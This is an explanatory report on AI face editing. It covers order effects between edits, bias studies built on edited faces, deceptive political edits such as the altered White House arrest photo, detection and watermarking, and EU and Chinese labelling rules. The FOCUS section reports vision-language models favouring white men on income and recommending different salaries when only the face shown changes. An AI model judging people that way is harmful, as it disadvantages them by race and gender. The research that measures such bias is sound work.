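Adding latent directions gives the same code in any order. With curved paths, the direction of movement depends on the current position, so the first edit changes how the second one proceeds, and applying them in a different order can change the result.

*Deep Curvilinear Editing* (Aoshima and Matsubara, 2022) measured this effect in StyleGAN2 by applying pairs of edits in both orders and comparing the attribute scores of the results. For the pair age and gender, the scores differed by 11.4% and 6.6% with WarpedGANSpace, an existing method that uses curved paths. For the two other pairs, the differences were 1% to 4%. Edits along straight lines gave differences close to zero.

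Their own method keeps the curves but makes the order irrelevant. An invertible network f converts the code z into a second space in which each attribute has its own straight axis e. The software adds the edits there and converts the result back:

z′ = f⁻¹(f(z) + t₁e₁ + t₂e₂)

The sum inside the brackets is the same in either order, while the path in the original space can bend. The differences between orders fell below 0.7%. The method also preserved likeness better than the two other methods. Averaged over the paper's six attributes, similarity to the original face fell by about 16%, compared with about 25% for each of the others. The method can't handle attributes that are simply present or absent, such as sunglasses, so it would not suit the glasses in the running example.

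Even when the order of edits doesn't affect the result, editing one attribute can still change another. With the straight-line method, raising the score for bangs by 0.1 changed the age score by 0.175. Aoshima and Matsubara's method also failed to separate bangs from age. Both methods find their directions without labels and match them to attributes afterwards, which probably makes such overlaps more common.

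For systems that edit one picture after another, Yang and colleagues compared two orders of changing hair colour, bangs and glasses. They trained their system, CCR, with a loss that penalises any difference between the final pictures x_A and x_B from the two orders:

L_con = E[‖x_A − x_B‖₁]

The first column of results below shows the average of the paper's accuracies for single edits, with hair colour, bangs and glasses weighted equally. The other columns show the accuracy after all three edits.

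| System | Single edits | Three edits, first order | Three edits, second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttGAN | 84% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| STGAN | 74% | 40.2% | 47.5% |
| HiSD | 74% | 53.0% | 57.2% |
| CCR | 87% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The order of the edits changed the results by four to seven points for the three older systems and by about one point for CCR. Editing three times instead of once made a much larger difference. AttGAN and STGAN often lost earlier changes while making later ones. The exact values need some caution because the printed accuracy formula counts wrong labels, although the paper treats higher values as better.

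Yang and colleagues also tried to undo the edits in reverse order. STGAN appeared to remove 91% of the attributes, but largely because it had failed to add them. Even CCR's restored pictures matched the originals poorly, with a PSNR of 16.8 decibels. Keeping a copy of each earlier version is therefore safer than using the editor to reverse a change.

*A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* (2021) presents successive edits that don't need a fixed order. Its example pictures show that the system can start with any attribute, but this doesn't establish that every order produces the same face.

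These results all come from GANs. Nair and colleagues used a fixed order for every sequence, so their study doesn't show how much order matters for text-driven editors. Testing this would require running each order with several random seeds, because the seed also changes the image.

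## What are edited faces used for, and when do they deceive?

In 2025, researchers changed the skin tone of people in photographs to find out whether viewers underestimate the pain of Black patients. In January 2026, the White House published an altered photograph of an arrested protester in which she is crying and her skin appears darker. Changing skin tone is technically much the same in both cases. The experiment also relied on viewers believing the edited faces were real, but the researchers disclosed the editing afterwards and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. The White House presented its picture as a record of an event.

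An editor's mistakes also matter differently from one use to the next.

| Use | Most harmful error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trying on a haircut | Poor likeness | A customer judges the cut on a slimmer face than her own |
| Training data | Unrequested change | Every older face also gets glasses, and a model learns to treat glasses as a sign of age |
| Measuring bias | Unrequested change | A smile appears along with the new skin tone |
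| De-ageing a film actor | Poor likeness | The audience remembers the actor's younger face |
| Deceiving viewers | Poor realism | Garbled writing in the background gives the edit away |

In the last row, the error harms only the deceiver. A more realistic edit that preserves the likeness of the person pictured harms that person more.

### Try-ons, avatars and training data

Virtual hair try-on has to show both the face and the hairstyle accurately. If a system copies hairstyles imperfectly, as H-Adapter does, a customer who takes the result to a hairdresser might ask for a different cut from the one she chose. Avatars allow more freedom, because a player may want a recognisable face, an idealised one or a cartoon, and only the player can say which changes are mistakes.

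Likeness doesn't matter for training data made of invented faces, such as GANalyzer's, unless the data is for a face recognition system. Such a system has to learn that several pictures show one person, so an edit that destroys the likeness makes the picture's label wrong.

### The same grimace with lighter and darker skin

If viewers see less pain in photographs of Black patients than of white ones, the cause could be prejudice or a real difference between the faces, since no two people grimace in exactly the same way. To separate these causes, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *From Deception to Perception*, used editing to show the same grimace on lighter and darker skin.

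The team started with 100 photographs of Black and white people in pain, supplied by a digital pain management company, and converted them to greyscale. Everyone looked either 18 to 34 or at least 55. The team made three more versions of each picture by changing the skin tone, the apparent age or both, which gave 400 images. They used StyleGAN with several of the tools described earlier, including StyleCLIP for skin tone and InterFaceGAN for age. They didn't change the shape of the features because a different nose or mouth could itself change how much pain a face seems to express. They gave the edited faces more neutral hairstyles to reduce racial cues.

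The team recruited 2,000 assessors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 1,200 on Credamo, a similar platform where all the assessors were Chinese. Each assessor scored the movements of one face, from which the team calculated a standard measure of pain:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU stands for action unit, a movement of particular facial muscles. The units in the formula are lowered brows (4), raised cheeks (6), tightened eyelids (7), a wrinkled nose (9), a raised upper lip (10) and closed eyes (43). Closed eyes are scored 0 or 1 and the others from 0 to 5, so the maximum total is 16. A face with scores of 3, 2, 4, 1, 3 and 1, in that order, totals 3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 11.

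| Version of the faces | Average score, Mechanical Turk | Average score, Credamo |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11.93 | 10.60 |
| Black | 10.83 | 9.56 |
| Older | 11.57 | 10.34 |
| Younger | 11.19 | 9.83 |

The same people received scores about 10% higher with light skin than with dark skin on both platforms. Looking older raised the scores by 3% to 5%.

These gaps measure bias only if the edits didn't change the expression. The team's checks partly support that assumption. A deepfake detector and the assessors accepted all 300 edited pictures as real, and a recognition system still matched each one to its original. The positions of facial landmarks didn't differ significantly between versions either, but BlazeFace, the software used to find them, marks only six points: the eyes, the ears, the tip of the nose and the mouth. It can't detect a furrowed brow or a wrinkled nose, which count towards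 the pain score.

Skin tone could also affect how visible an expression is. In a greyscale picture, shallow creases may be harder to see on darker skin, and the largest racial difference was in the scores for nose wrinkling. Assessors would then underrate a Black patient's pain without any prejudice, though the patient could suffer just as much as a result. This can't be the whole explanation, because the dark-skinned versions scored higher for raised cheeks and a raised upper lip. The age result is more doubtful, because ageing a face adds lines around the eyes and brow, and an assessor could easily mistake some of them for signs of pain.

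The team then used the edited pairs to reduce bias in a neural network that predicts pain from photographs. They trained it with the average of the scores for the light-skinned and dark-skinned versions of each face. If one version had scored 14 and the other 12, both got 13. The gap between the network's predictions for the two versions fell from 1.29% to 0.97%, a reduction of a quarter. The paper reports a third because it divides by the smaller number. Giving the network each person's race, age and gender brought its predictions closer to a doctor's ratings but widened the gap to 13.4%. Combining the two methods kept the closer match and reduced the gap to 3.1%.

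### FOCUS: ten versions of one photograph

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, raise the same difficulty as human assessors. If a model predicts a lower salary for a Black woman than for a white man, the difference may come from her clothes or the room behind her. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a dataset built to rule out such explanations.

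The researchers chose eight photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook). They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern) and two genders, for a total of 480 images. Every edit used the same instruction, which was to change the face but keep the clothes, pose, expression, approximate age and background. Small changes to hair and accessories were allowed where the new face needed them.

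The team gave these pictures to five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three kinds of test:

- **Pairs.** The model saw two versions of one photograph and chose who seemed to earn more, who seemed better educated, or whom it would rather ask for directions. Ten versions make 45 pairs, so each question involved 2,160 comparisons. The team showed every pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, 19.2% of the total.
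- **Single pictures.** The model chose a salary range or a level of education for one person.
- **Salary recommendations.** The model read a short biography, saw a portrait and recommended a salary. Every portrait appeared with all 50 biographies for its occupation.

In the pairs, models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as the people to ask for directions. On income, they often favoured white men and seldom chose Black women. In 59% to 79% of the pairings between groups, depending on the model, one group was chosen more than 90% of the time. Changing only the face shown with a biography could also change the recommended salary, most strongly for CEOs, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models and occupations.

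The results for pairs need careful interpretation because the model was instructed to approximate how people in society judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that reports a stereotype has therefore followed the instruction. Chen and colleagues say the results held under other wordings of the prompt. The salary recommendations are still better evidence of how a model might behave in use, since that prompt only casts the model as a hiring manager.

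FOCUS also gives some idea of how much clothes and surroundings contribute to bias. It compares Gemini's answers on FOCUS images with its answers on VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs, using a measure that rises as one group's answers depart from the overall pattern. For Black people's salaries, the measure was 19.4 on VisBias and 3.9 on FOCUS. For their education, it was 2.5 on VisBias and 4.9 on FOCUS, so removing the context doesn't always make a model look less biased.

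### When the edit distorts the experiment

Both studies measure a gap that can contain more than the effect of the trait:

measured gap = effect of the trait + Σ cⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is how much more often an unrequested change j, such as a smile, appears in one group's pictures than in the other's, and cⱼ is how strongly the viewer or model responds to it. Suppose the editor adds smiles to the white versions 10 percentage points more often than to the Black versions, and a smile raises the chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. The smiles alone then produce a gap of 0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points. If the editor added smiles equally often to both groups, their average effect would cancel out.

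Chen and colleagues found that 12.1% of the FOCUS images had a different expression from most versions of the same photograph. When they left these out of the test about asking for directions, the groups' results stayed very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The relative salary gap between men and women was 0.112 in pictures where the face's new gender matched the original body and clothes, and 0.148 where it didn't, so mismatched bodies may have enlarged the effect but didn't create it.

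Other side effects are harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an edit may also have changed how old a person looks, and a model could reasonably predict a higher salary for someone who looks ten years older. GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the pictures it checked. This confirms that the edits were clear, but the faces may still not be typical of real people. The choice of editor seems to matter less, since the single-picture results followed a similar pattern with other editors.

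### The arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. One of the church's pastors is an official of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. At 10:21 that morning, Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest on X in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. At 10:54, according to an Associated Press fact check in The Republic, the White House posted an altered version in which her mouth is open, her forehead is wrinkled and tears run down her face. The White House called her a "far-left agitator" in the caption and did not disclose the change in the post.

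Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered picture, CBS News reported in *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. By that afternoon, people had viewed it about 2.5 million times, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. X users attached a note describing it as digitally altered.

Several kinds of evidence show that the image was altered. The fact check found the same badge in the same position in both pictures, and the same lights shining through a curtain, so they can't be photographs from different moments. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, overlaid the pictures and reached the same conclusion. Levy Armstrong's husband also filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026) reported in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating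 images* that his video lasts more than seven minutes and never shows her crying.

The automatic checks were less consistent. Google's AI tools hide a watermark called SynthID in the pictures they produce. A first check for it indicated that someone had used those tools on the White House version, but a later check indicated that the same picture was authentic. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reports that Google told reporters it was trying to understand the discrepancy but didn't explain it. The Intercept had to revise the article and its headline. The New York Times ran a separate detector from the company Resemble AI, which rated Noem's picture as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House version, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF. The Times also got nearly identical pictures from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, so the look of the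 image can't identify the tool. Farid considered AI likely but said the method was unclear.

PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026), citing The Guardian, noted that the darker skin is visible when the two versions are side by side. EFF argues that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to exploit racial prejudice, and recalls the criticism of *Time* magazine for darkening a photograph of O.J. Simpson on its cover in 1994. But image editors also change skin tone without being asked. Seo and colleagues mostly saw them lighten it, which makes an accident somewhat less likely here, though the study tested different instructions. The picture alone can't show whether anyone intended the change, but whoever published it was responsible for checking it either way.

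Kaelan Dorr, the White House deputy communications director, defended the post, writing, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports a statement to NOTUS that also described the account's posts as memes. According to TheWrap, CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale reported that the White House had confirmed the image was fake. David Rand of Cornell University told Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke. The administration's earlier cartoons were recognisable as jokes, but this picture looked like an ordinary news photograph.

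Defence lawyers disagreed about the legal consequences. Levy Armstrong's lawyer said the picture could prejudice potential jurors, and another told The Intercept that he would use it as evidence of a political prosecution. A third did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose a meaningful sanction. Burris reports in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* that the case was still before the court in November 2026, when Levy Armstrong's lawyers disputed the government's account of what she had said in the church.

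### The supporters of Reform UK

Sarah Pochin is a member of parliament (MP) for Reform UK, a British party that campaigns for lower immigration. On 12 April 2026, she posted a photograph of herself with local campaigners who appear to be white. Within hours, people were sharing an edited version in which the campaigners appear to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) traced the earliest copy it could find to an account that had posted other false pictures of the party's politicians. Edited versions of two photographs from Lee Anderson, another Reform UK MP, also changed the supporters' ethnicity, and one included a sign welcoming "clueless voters".

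Here the SynthID result was consistent with the other evidence. Google's Gemini reported the watermark, the leaflets in the picture had meaningless text on them, and a party official confirmed that the picture was fake. The original was also available for comparison, as in the Levy Armstrong case.

The sign in Anderson's picture suggests mockery, but the account's owner hadn't explained the purpose when Full Fact published its article. Some viewers took the Pochin picture seriously, and one commented that they had "just gone off Reform UK". The edit misrepresented Pochin without altering her face, and it worked only because she remained recognisable. Nobody needed to recognise the campaigners, so a poor likeness would have gone unnoticed. FOCUS uses almost the same edit, but its pictures come with labels describing what changed.

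### Posing as someone else

People also edit their own faces to appear to be a different gender or age. In March 2021, a Japanese television programme revealed that the young woman on a popular motorcycling Twitter account was a 50-year-old man. He had changed his face with FaceApp, and said people wouldn't want to look at an ordinary middle-aged man. The rides were real, but his followers were mistaken about who was riding. The man in the VICE report, who used a gender filter to get matches on Tinder, misled people about something that mattered more to them, because they were choosing whom to meet.

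A persona of this kind needs the same face in every picture, but that face doesn't have to resemble the real person, and a resemblance may even be a risk. Such an edit is harder to expose than an altered press photograph because viewers usually have no original to compare it with.

Edits can also deceive software. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) found that changes to a minor's appearance can raise the age estimated by automated age checks.

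### How common is it?

Nobody has a reliable count of edited faces in politics. In Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026), Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame called edited images "commonplace in partisan politics". Huamani describes a flood of AI-edited pictures from across the political spectrum after two fatal shootings by federal officers in Minneapolis in January 2026. These are informed impressions, and they cover entirely invented scenes as well as edited faces. NOTUS found it unclear how much the White House uses such technology, even for a single well-known account.

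Counting the cases that fact-checkers have exposed wouldn't give the total number of deceptive edits either. Fact-checkers tend to investigate pictures that spread widely and show prominent people, and their work is much easier when the original is available. A retouched dating profile usually meets none of these conditions. The total depends on what share of deceptive edits fact-checkers expose, which no study cited here measures. If they expose half, 100 known cases imply 200 in total, but if they expose one in a hundred, the total is 10,000.

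It is unclear how many edited faces are deceptive or how many people they deceive. OpenAI's figure of 4 billion images a week doesn't count edited faces separately, let alone deceptive ones. The 2.5 million views of the Levy Armstrong picture include people who had already seen the original or read the note beneath it. Comments under the Pochin picture show that some viewers believed it, but not how many.

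## Can an edit be detected, located or labelled?

When someone turns the hair in the studio portrait blond, the woman's face, blouse and background still come from a real photograph. A wholly generated portrait gives a detector much more evidence, because every part of it is synthetic. A face swap can leave a seam where one person's face meets another's head. *Detecting and Recovering Sequential DeepFake Manipulation* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2022) mentions a detector, Face X-ray, that looks for this boundary. An attribute edit involves no second face, so it may have no such seam.

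Detection establishes only whether software altered the blond portrait. Localisation marks the altered pixels, in this case the hair. Sequence recovery lists the edits in order, for example "hair colour, then glasses".

### Detecting an edit

Many detectors that do well on older test collections fail on pictures from current editors. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited real photographs with six models, including Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image 2, mostly by removing or replacing one object. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on real and altered pictures; guessing gives 50%. Detectors that had scored 91% to 96% on a collection whose newest generator dates from 2022 scored 43% to 67% on the edited photographs and 52% to 79% on pictures that recent models had generated from scratch. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports the same ranking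 for a single off-the-shelf detector. Neither test focused on faces, so they are only indirect evidence about edits to hair or age.

Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, investigated what detectors respond to. A latent diffusion model compresses the whole photograph before an edit and rebuilds the whole photograph afterwards, so even the background changes slightly. The team describes a photograph as

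x = s + n

where s is the scene and n is random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed version keeps s but has little room for n, and a decoder can't guess random noise, so it leaves most of it out. Suppose that the scene contributes a variance of 6 to the finest detail and the noise contributes 4. The photograph then has a variance of 10 and the rebuilt copy about 6. The copy is too smooth everywhere, by an amount that people barely see but software can measure.

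Many detectors rely on this smoothness instead of the edit. One of them classified 91% of genuine photographs as fake after the team compressed and rebuilt them without editing them. The team then compared two versions of each edited picture with identical synthetic content. The generator's traces covered the whole picture in one version and only the edited region in the other.

| Detector | Accuracy, traces everywhere | Accuracy, traces in edited region only | Edits caught, traces everywhere | Edits caught, traces in edited region only |
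|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94% | 55% | 89% | 11% |
| DDA | 98% | 58% | 98% | 20% |
| B-Free | 97% | 81% | 98% | 65% |
| Two commercial services | 91–93% | 55% | 83–86% | 10–12% |

B-Free performed best, but its accuracy fell to 56% when the edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, as most edits did. The edits came from older diffusion models, and faces made up about a tenth of the collection. Edits that leave the background untouched are harder to detect, but ordinary editing software can produce them too, so such an edit doesn't imply that anyone tried to evade detection.

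These figures also affect how likely a positive result is to be correct. One of the commercial services wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real photographs. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are edited, it would wrongly flag about 59 real ones. If the edits left traces across the whole picture, it would catch 83 of them, and 58% of its warnings would be correct. If they left traces only in the edited region, it would catch 10, and about one warning in seven would be correct.

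People do little better. In a study by Nebioglu and colleagues, 153 participants judged 63.8% of pictures correctly when the traces covered the whole picture and 56.2% when they didn't. For wholly generated portraits, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 54%, and participants needed more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than chance. Few people look that long at a picture in a social media feed. People may also notice an edited region without recognising that it was edited. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), which tracked the gaze of 59 people viewing locally edited pictures, treats these as separate stages.

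### Finding the edited region

*DiffFace-Edit* (Ding, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of more than two million edited faces for testing localisation. The team used six diffusion models to redraw the nose, eyebrows, hair, eyes, lips, mouth, neck or ears in CelebA-HQ portraits. Each picture has one to four edited regions. The team left out the skin because editing it often distorted the whole face. The dataset therefore covers hair well but provides little evidence about edits to age or skin tone, which mostly change the skin.

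A localiser produces a mask of the pixels it considers edited. The usual score, F1, compares this mask with the true one:

F1 = 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in the localiser's mask + pixels in the true mask)

If the edited hair covers 1,000 pixels and the localiser marks 800, of which 600 are hair, the score is (2 × 600) / (1,000 + 800) = 0.67, where 1 is a perfect mask.

Ding and colleagues trained eight localisers on photographs edited in a single region, with the rest of the image unchanged. They tested the localisers on similar images and on images where the generator had also left traces outside the edited region. The table shows average F1 across the six diffusion models for five of the eight localisers.

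| Localiser | Strictly local edits | Generator's traces elsewhere too |
|---|---|---|
| IML-ViT | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Mesoscopic Insights | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| MMFusion | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Generator traces across the whole picture helped the detectors that Nebioglu and colleagues tested, but they severely impair localisation. This is probably because detection only requires evidence that a generator processed the picture, while localisation relies on a difference between the edited region and its surroundings. If the generator has redrawn both, much of that difference disappears. Text-driven editors usually redraw the whole picture, so their edits are probably harder to locate.

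Performance collapsed partly because the localisers had never seen pictures with traces elsewhere during training. When they were trained and tested on such pictures with edited ears, their average F1 was 0.51. It was 0.38 for pictures in which the generator had removed an ear and filled the gap, although these looked more consistent to the eye. The average also fell as the training pictures included more types of edited region, from 0.75 with one type to 0.22 with five and 0.17 with all eight.

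*LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) used 231,000 pictures from four editors that follow written instructions. Existing localisers again did much worse on these than on older forgeries, and localisers trained on one editor's pictures adapted poorly to another's.

### Recovering the edits and their order

Shao and colleagues introduced the task of sequence recovery in 2022 with the Seq-DeepFake dataset, in which each picture went through one to five edits. In 35,166 pictures, a GAN replaced features such as the eyes or nose with those of other people. Another 49,920 pictures have edited attributes, including age, glasses, smile and bangs. The original faces in this second group also came from a GAN, so a system can't succeed just by detecting that a GAN made the picture.

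The order of edits can leave evidence in an image because facial features are entangled. In one of the team's examples, adding bangs and then a smile produced a different amount of hair on the forehead than adding the smile first. A system might therefore infer the order from how the features fit together.

The team's model, SeqFakeFormer, treats the problem like writing a caption for a picture:

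1. An image network extracts features from every part of the face.
2. A transformer encoder compares the parts with one another, to pick up relations that an edit has disturbed.
3. A decoder names one edit at a time, taking into account those it has already named, until it predicts that the list is complete.

The decoder also learns roughly where each kind of edit belongs. For every edit it predicts a centre (t_h, t_w) and a height and width (r_h, r_w), and gives each position in the picture the weight

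M = exp(−(h − t_h)² / 4r_h² − (w − t_w)² / 4r_w²)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0.37 at a point 2r_h above it, so the decoder attends less to features there.

Shao and colleagues scored the results in two ways. Suppose the true sequence of edits is eyebrows, hair, lips, and the model predicts only eyebrows, hair. Fixed accuracy pads both lists to five places with "no edit", so four of five places match, or 80%. Adaptive accuracy stops at the end of the longer list, so two of three match, or 67%.

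| System | Replaced features, fixed / adaptive | Edited attributes, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 69.7% / 50.6% | 66.7% / 46.0% |
| Best adapted deepfake detector | 71.9% / 53.9% | 67.6% / 47.5% |
| SeqFakeFormer | 72.7% / 55.3% | 68.9% / 49.6% |

Fixed accuracy makes all the detectors look better than they are. In the group with replaced features, a program that always answered "no edit" would score about 40%, because so many places are empty. SeqFakeFormer also leads ordinary detectors by only one or two points.

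With a correct list of the edits, the team could reverse them to approximate the original face. For 100 faces, the embeddings of the recovered pictures were closer to those of the originals when the software undid the edits in the right order than in a wrong one. The team used the same editing system that had made the changes, which an investigator will rarely have. Reversing an edit also can't restore information that the edit destroyed. If a beard has replaced a scar on someone's chin, removing the beard produces a plausible chin without the scar.

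*SEED* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with diffusion models. Its 91,526 pictures each have one to four edits to the eyes, eyebrows, lips, hair, glasses or hat, and an answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence matches. The paper's system, FAITH, adds information about very fine detail to SeqFakeFormer's design.

| Number of edits | SeqFakeFormer | FAITH |
|---|---|---|
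| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 23.4% |

If each edit in a four-edit sequence were as easy to identify as a single edit, FAITH would recover 0.934⁴ = 76% of those sequences. The actual figure is less than a third of that, so later edits seem to hide earlier ones. The perfect score on unedited photographs is less impressive than it looks because only the edited pictures had passed through a diffusion model.

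### After a picture has been shared

*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) describes four steps that social networks usually apply to uploaded pictures: converting the format, shrinking large pictures, enhancing them and compressing them as JPEG files. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, whose edges can resemble the traces of a deepfake. The processing can therefore weaken real evidence of an edit and add misleading evidence.

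In *SEED*, FAITH recovered 68.8% of all edit sequences from clean files, 64.1% after mild JPEG compression and 44.8% after the strongest compression. With heavy random noise, it recovered 20.8%. Labelling every picture unedited would have scored about 20%, because a fifth of the test pictures were unedited.

These tests imitate what a platform does. *Robust Sequential DeepFake Detection* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2023) went further by combining six kinds of damage, including blur, noise and colour changes, at three strengths. Tests with real uploads are rarer. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) mentions one dataset, TrueFake, whose makers passed much of it through Facebook, X and Telegram.

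### Watermarks and signed histories

A checker can look for a mark that the editing tool added on purpose, instead of searching for accidental traces. SynthID, the Google watermark in the Levy Armstrong and Reform UK cases, is a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. Two neural networks are trained together, one to add the pattern and the other to detect it. The pattern runs through the whole picture, so it can survive some cropping and compression.

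A reliable positive result shows that a tool using SynthID produced or processed the picture. It doesn't show who used the tool, what they asked for or what the picture looked like before. Removing a lamp post from the background may give the same result as changing a person's apparent ethnicity. The detector can also be wrong, as the conflicting results for the Levy Armstrong picture showed.

C2PA, a standard named after the coalition of technology and media companies behind it, attaches a written history to the file. A camera or editing program records what it did. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs both with a secret key:

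signature = Sign(secret key, hash of picture + record of edits)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the picture without adding an entry, the recorded hash no longer matches. A valid history proves that the key's owner vouched for this record of this exact picture, but not that the record is complete or that the scene in front of the camera was genuine. For an edited portrait, the record can still be far more informative than a watermark, since it can list the edits and include a small copy of the earlier version.

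Both marks are easy to avoid by using a tool that doesn't add them. A screenshot also drops the signed history, and heavy processing may damage a watermark. A missing mark is therefore weakest as evidence that a picture is unedited when the editor wants to deceive, which is when the check matters most. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in a collection are edited and that 60% of those carry a readable mark. Among the unmarked pictures, the share of edited ones is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90), or about 4%. If people who want to deceive choose their tools so that only 10% of their edits carry a mark, the share is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%, close to the 10% in the whole collection.

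### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers both hidden marks and visible labels. Companies that provide generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can read, and must make a means of detection available. Professional users, whom the Act calls deployers, must label deep fakes in a way that viewers can recognise without a special tool, so the hidden mark alone isn't enough.

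According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code that describes how to comply. According to the law firm PLMJ, the code's methods include signed, time-stamped metadata and imperceptible watermarks. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) adds that signatories must combine at least two layers of marking where necessary. This makes sense for edited photographs because metadata can hold more information, while a watermark is harder to lose.

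The Act's definition of a deep fake covers more than swapped faces. It includes images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered, if they resemble existing people, animals, things, places or events and would lead someone to believe, wrongly, that they are authentic or true. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines of 20 July that content can meet this definition even if its publisher doesn't intend to deceive anyone. That could matter for the unrequested changes that Seo and colleagues measured, because a company that asks only for a new background might publish a portrait with lighter skin without noticing.

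The marking duty doesn't apply when a system only assists with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the picture or its meaning. The guidelines give minor colour corrections, slight lightening and red-eye removal as examples of exempt edits. Face replacement, "substantial facial modification" and a change of skin colour or body shape do require a mark. According to a separate passage, cosmetic adjustments may be too insignificant to make a picture a deep fake, depending on the context.

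Age edits are fairly easy to classify under the guidelines. Adding forty years to the woman in the portrait is a substantial facial modification, and the guidelines list de-ageing among the changes likely to give a false impression of authenticity. Hair colour is harder to classify because the guidelines don't include it in their examples of minor edits or of edits that need a mark. Turning black hair blond is more than a colour correction, but many people would call it cosmetic. The table applies the guidelines to several cases, and the answers marked "probably" are inferences.

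| Edit and use | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from a professional publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly brighter portrait | No | No |
| Black hair made blond in a fashion picture | Unclear | Probably not |
| Blond hair in an advertisement for a dye that can't produce it | Probably | Probably, because it could mislead buyers |
| Woman of thirty made seventy, shown as a current photograph | Yes | Probably |
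| Actor made younger in a film | Yes | Yes, in a form that doesn't spoil the film |
| Darker skin in a news photograph | Yes | Probably |

The lighter duty for films also covers other work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The ordinary rule applies to a picture that both informs and entertains.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. The Commission counts making a deep fake and posting it on social media as a personal activity, which falls outside the Act unless the person regularly earns money from it. The Act therefore wouldn't require a private individual in the EU to label a politician's photograph altered like the Reform UK pictures, though other laws might still apply. The editing tool would have to add a hidden mark, but the mark only has to show that AI generated or altered the picture, not what changed. Platforms don't have to preserve the mark, though the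 guidelines encourage them to.

### A different approach in China

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, explicitly cover the editing of personal attributes, alongside face generation and face swapping. Services that offer such technology must add a technical mark to the results, and also a conspicuous label if an edit significantly changes a person's identifying features and could mislead the public. Ageing someone by forty years seems more likely to meet that condition than dyeing their hair. Further rules, in effect since September 2025, require hidden labels in a file's metadata and oblige users who post AI-generated content to declare it. Unlike the EU's rules, they have no general exemption for private individuals.
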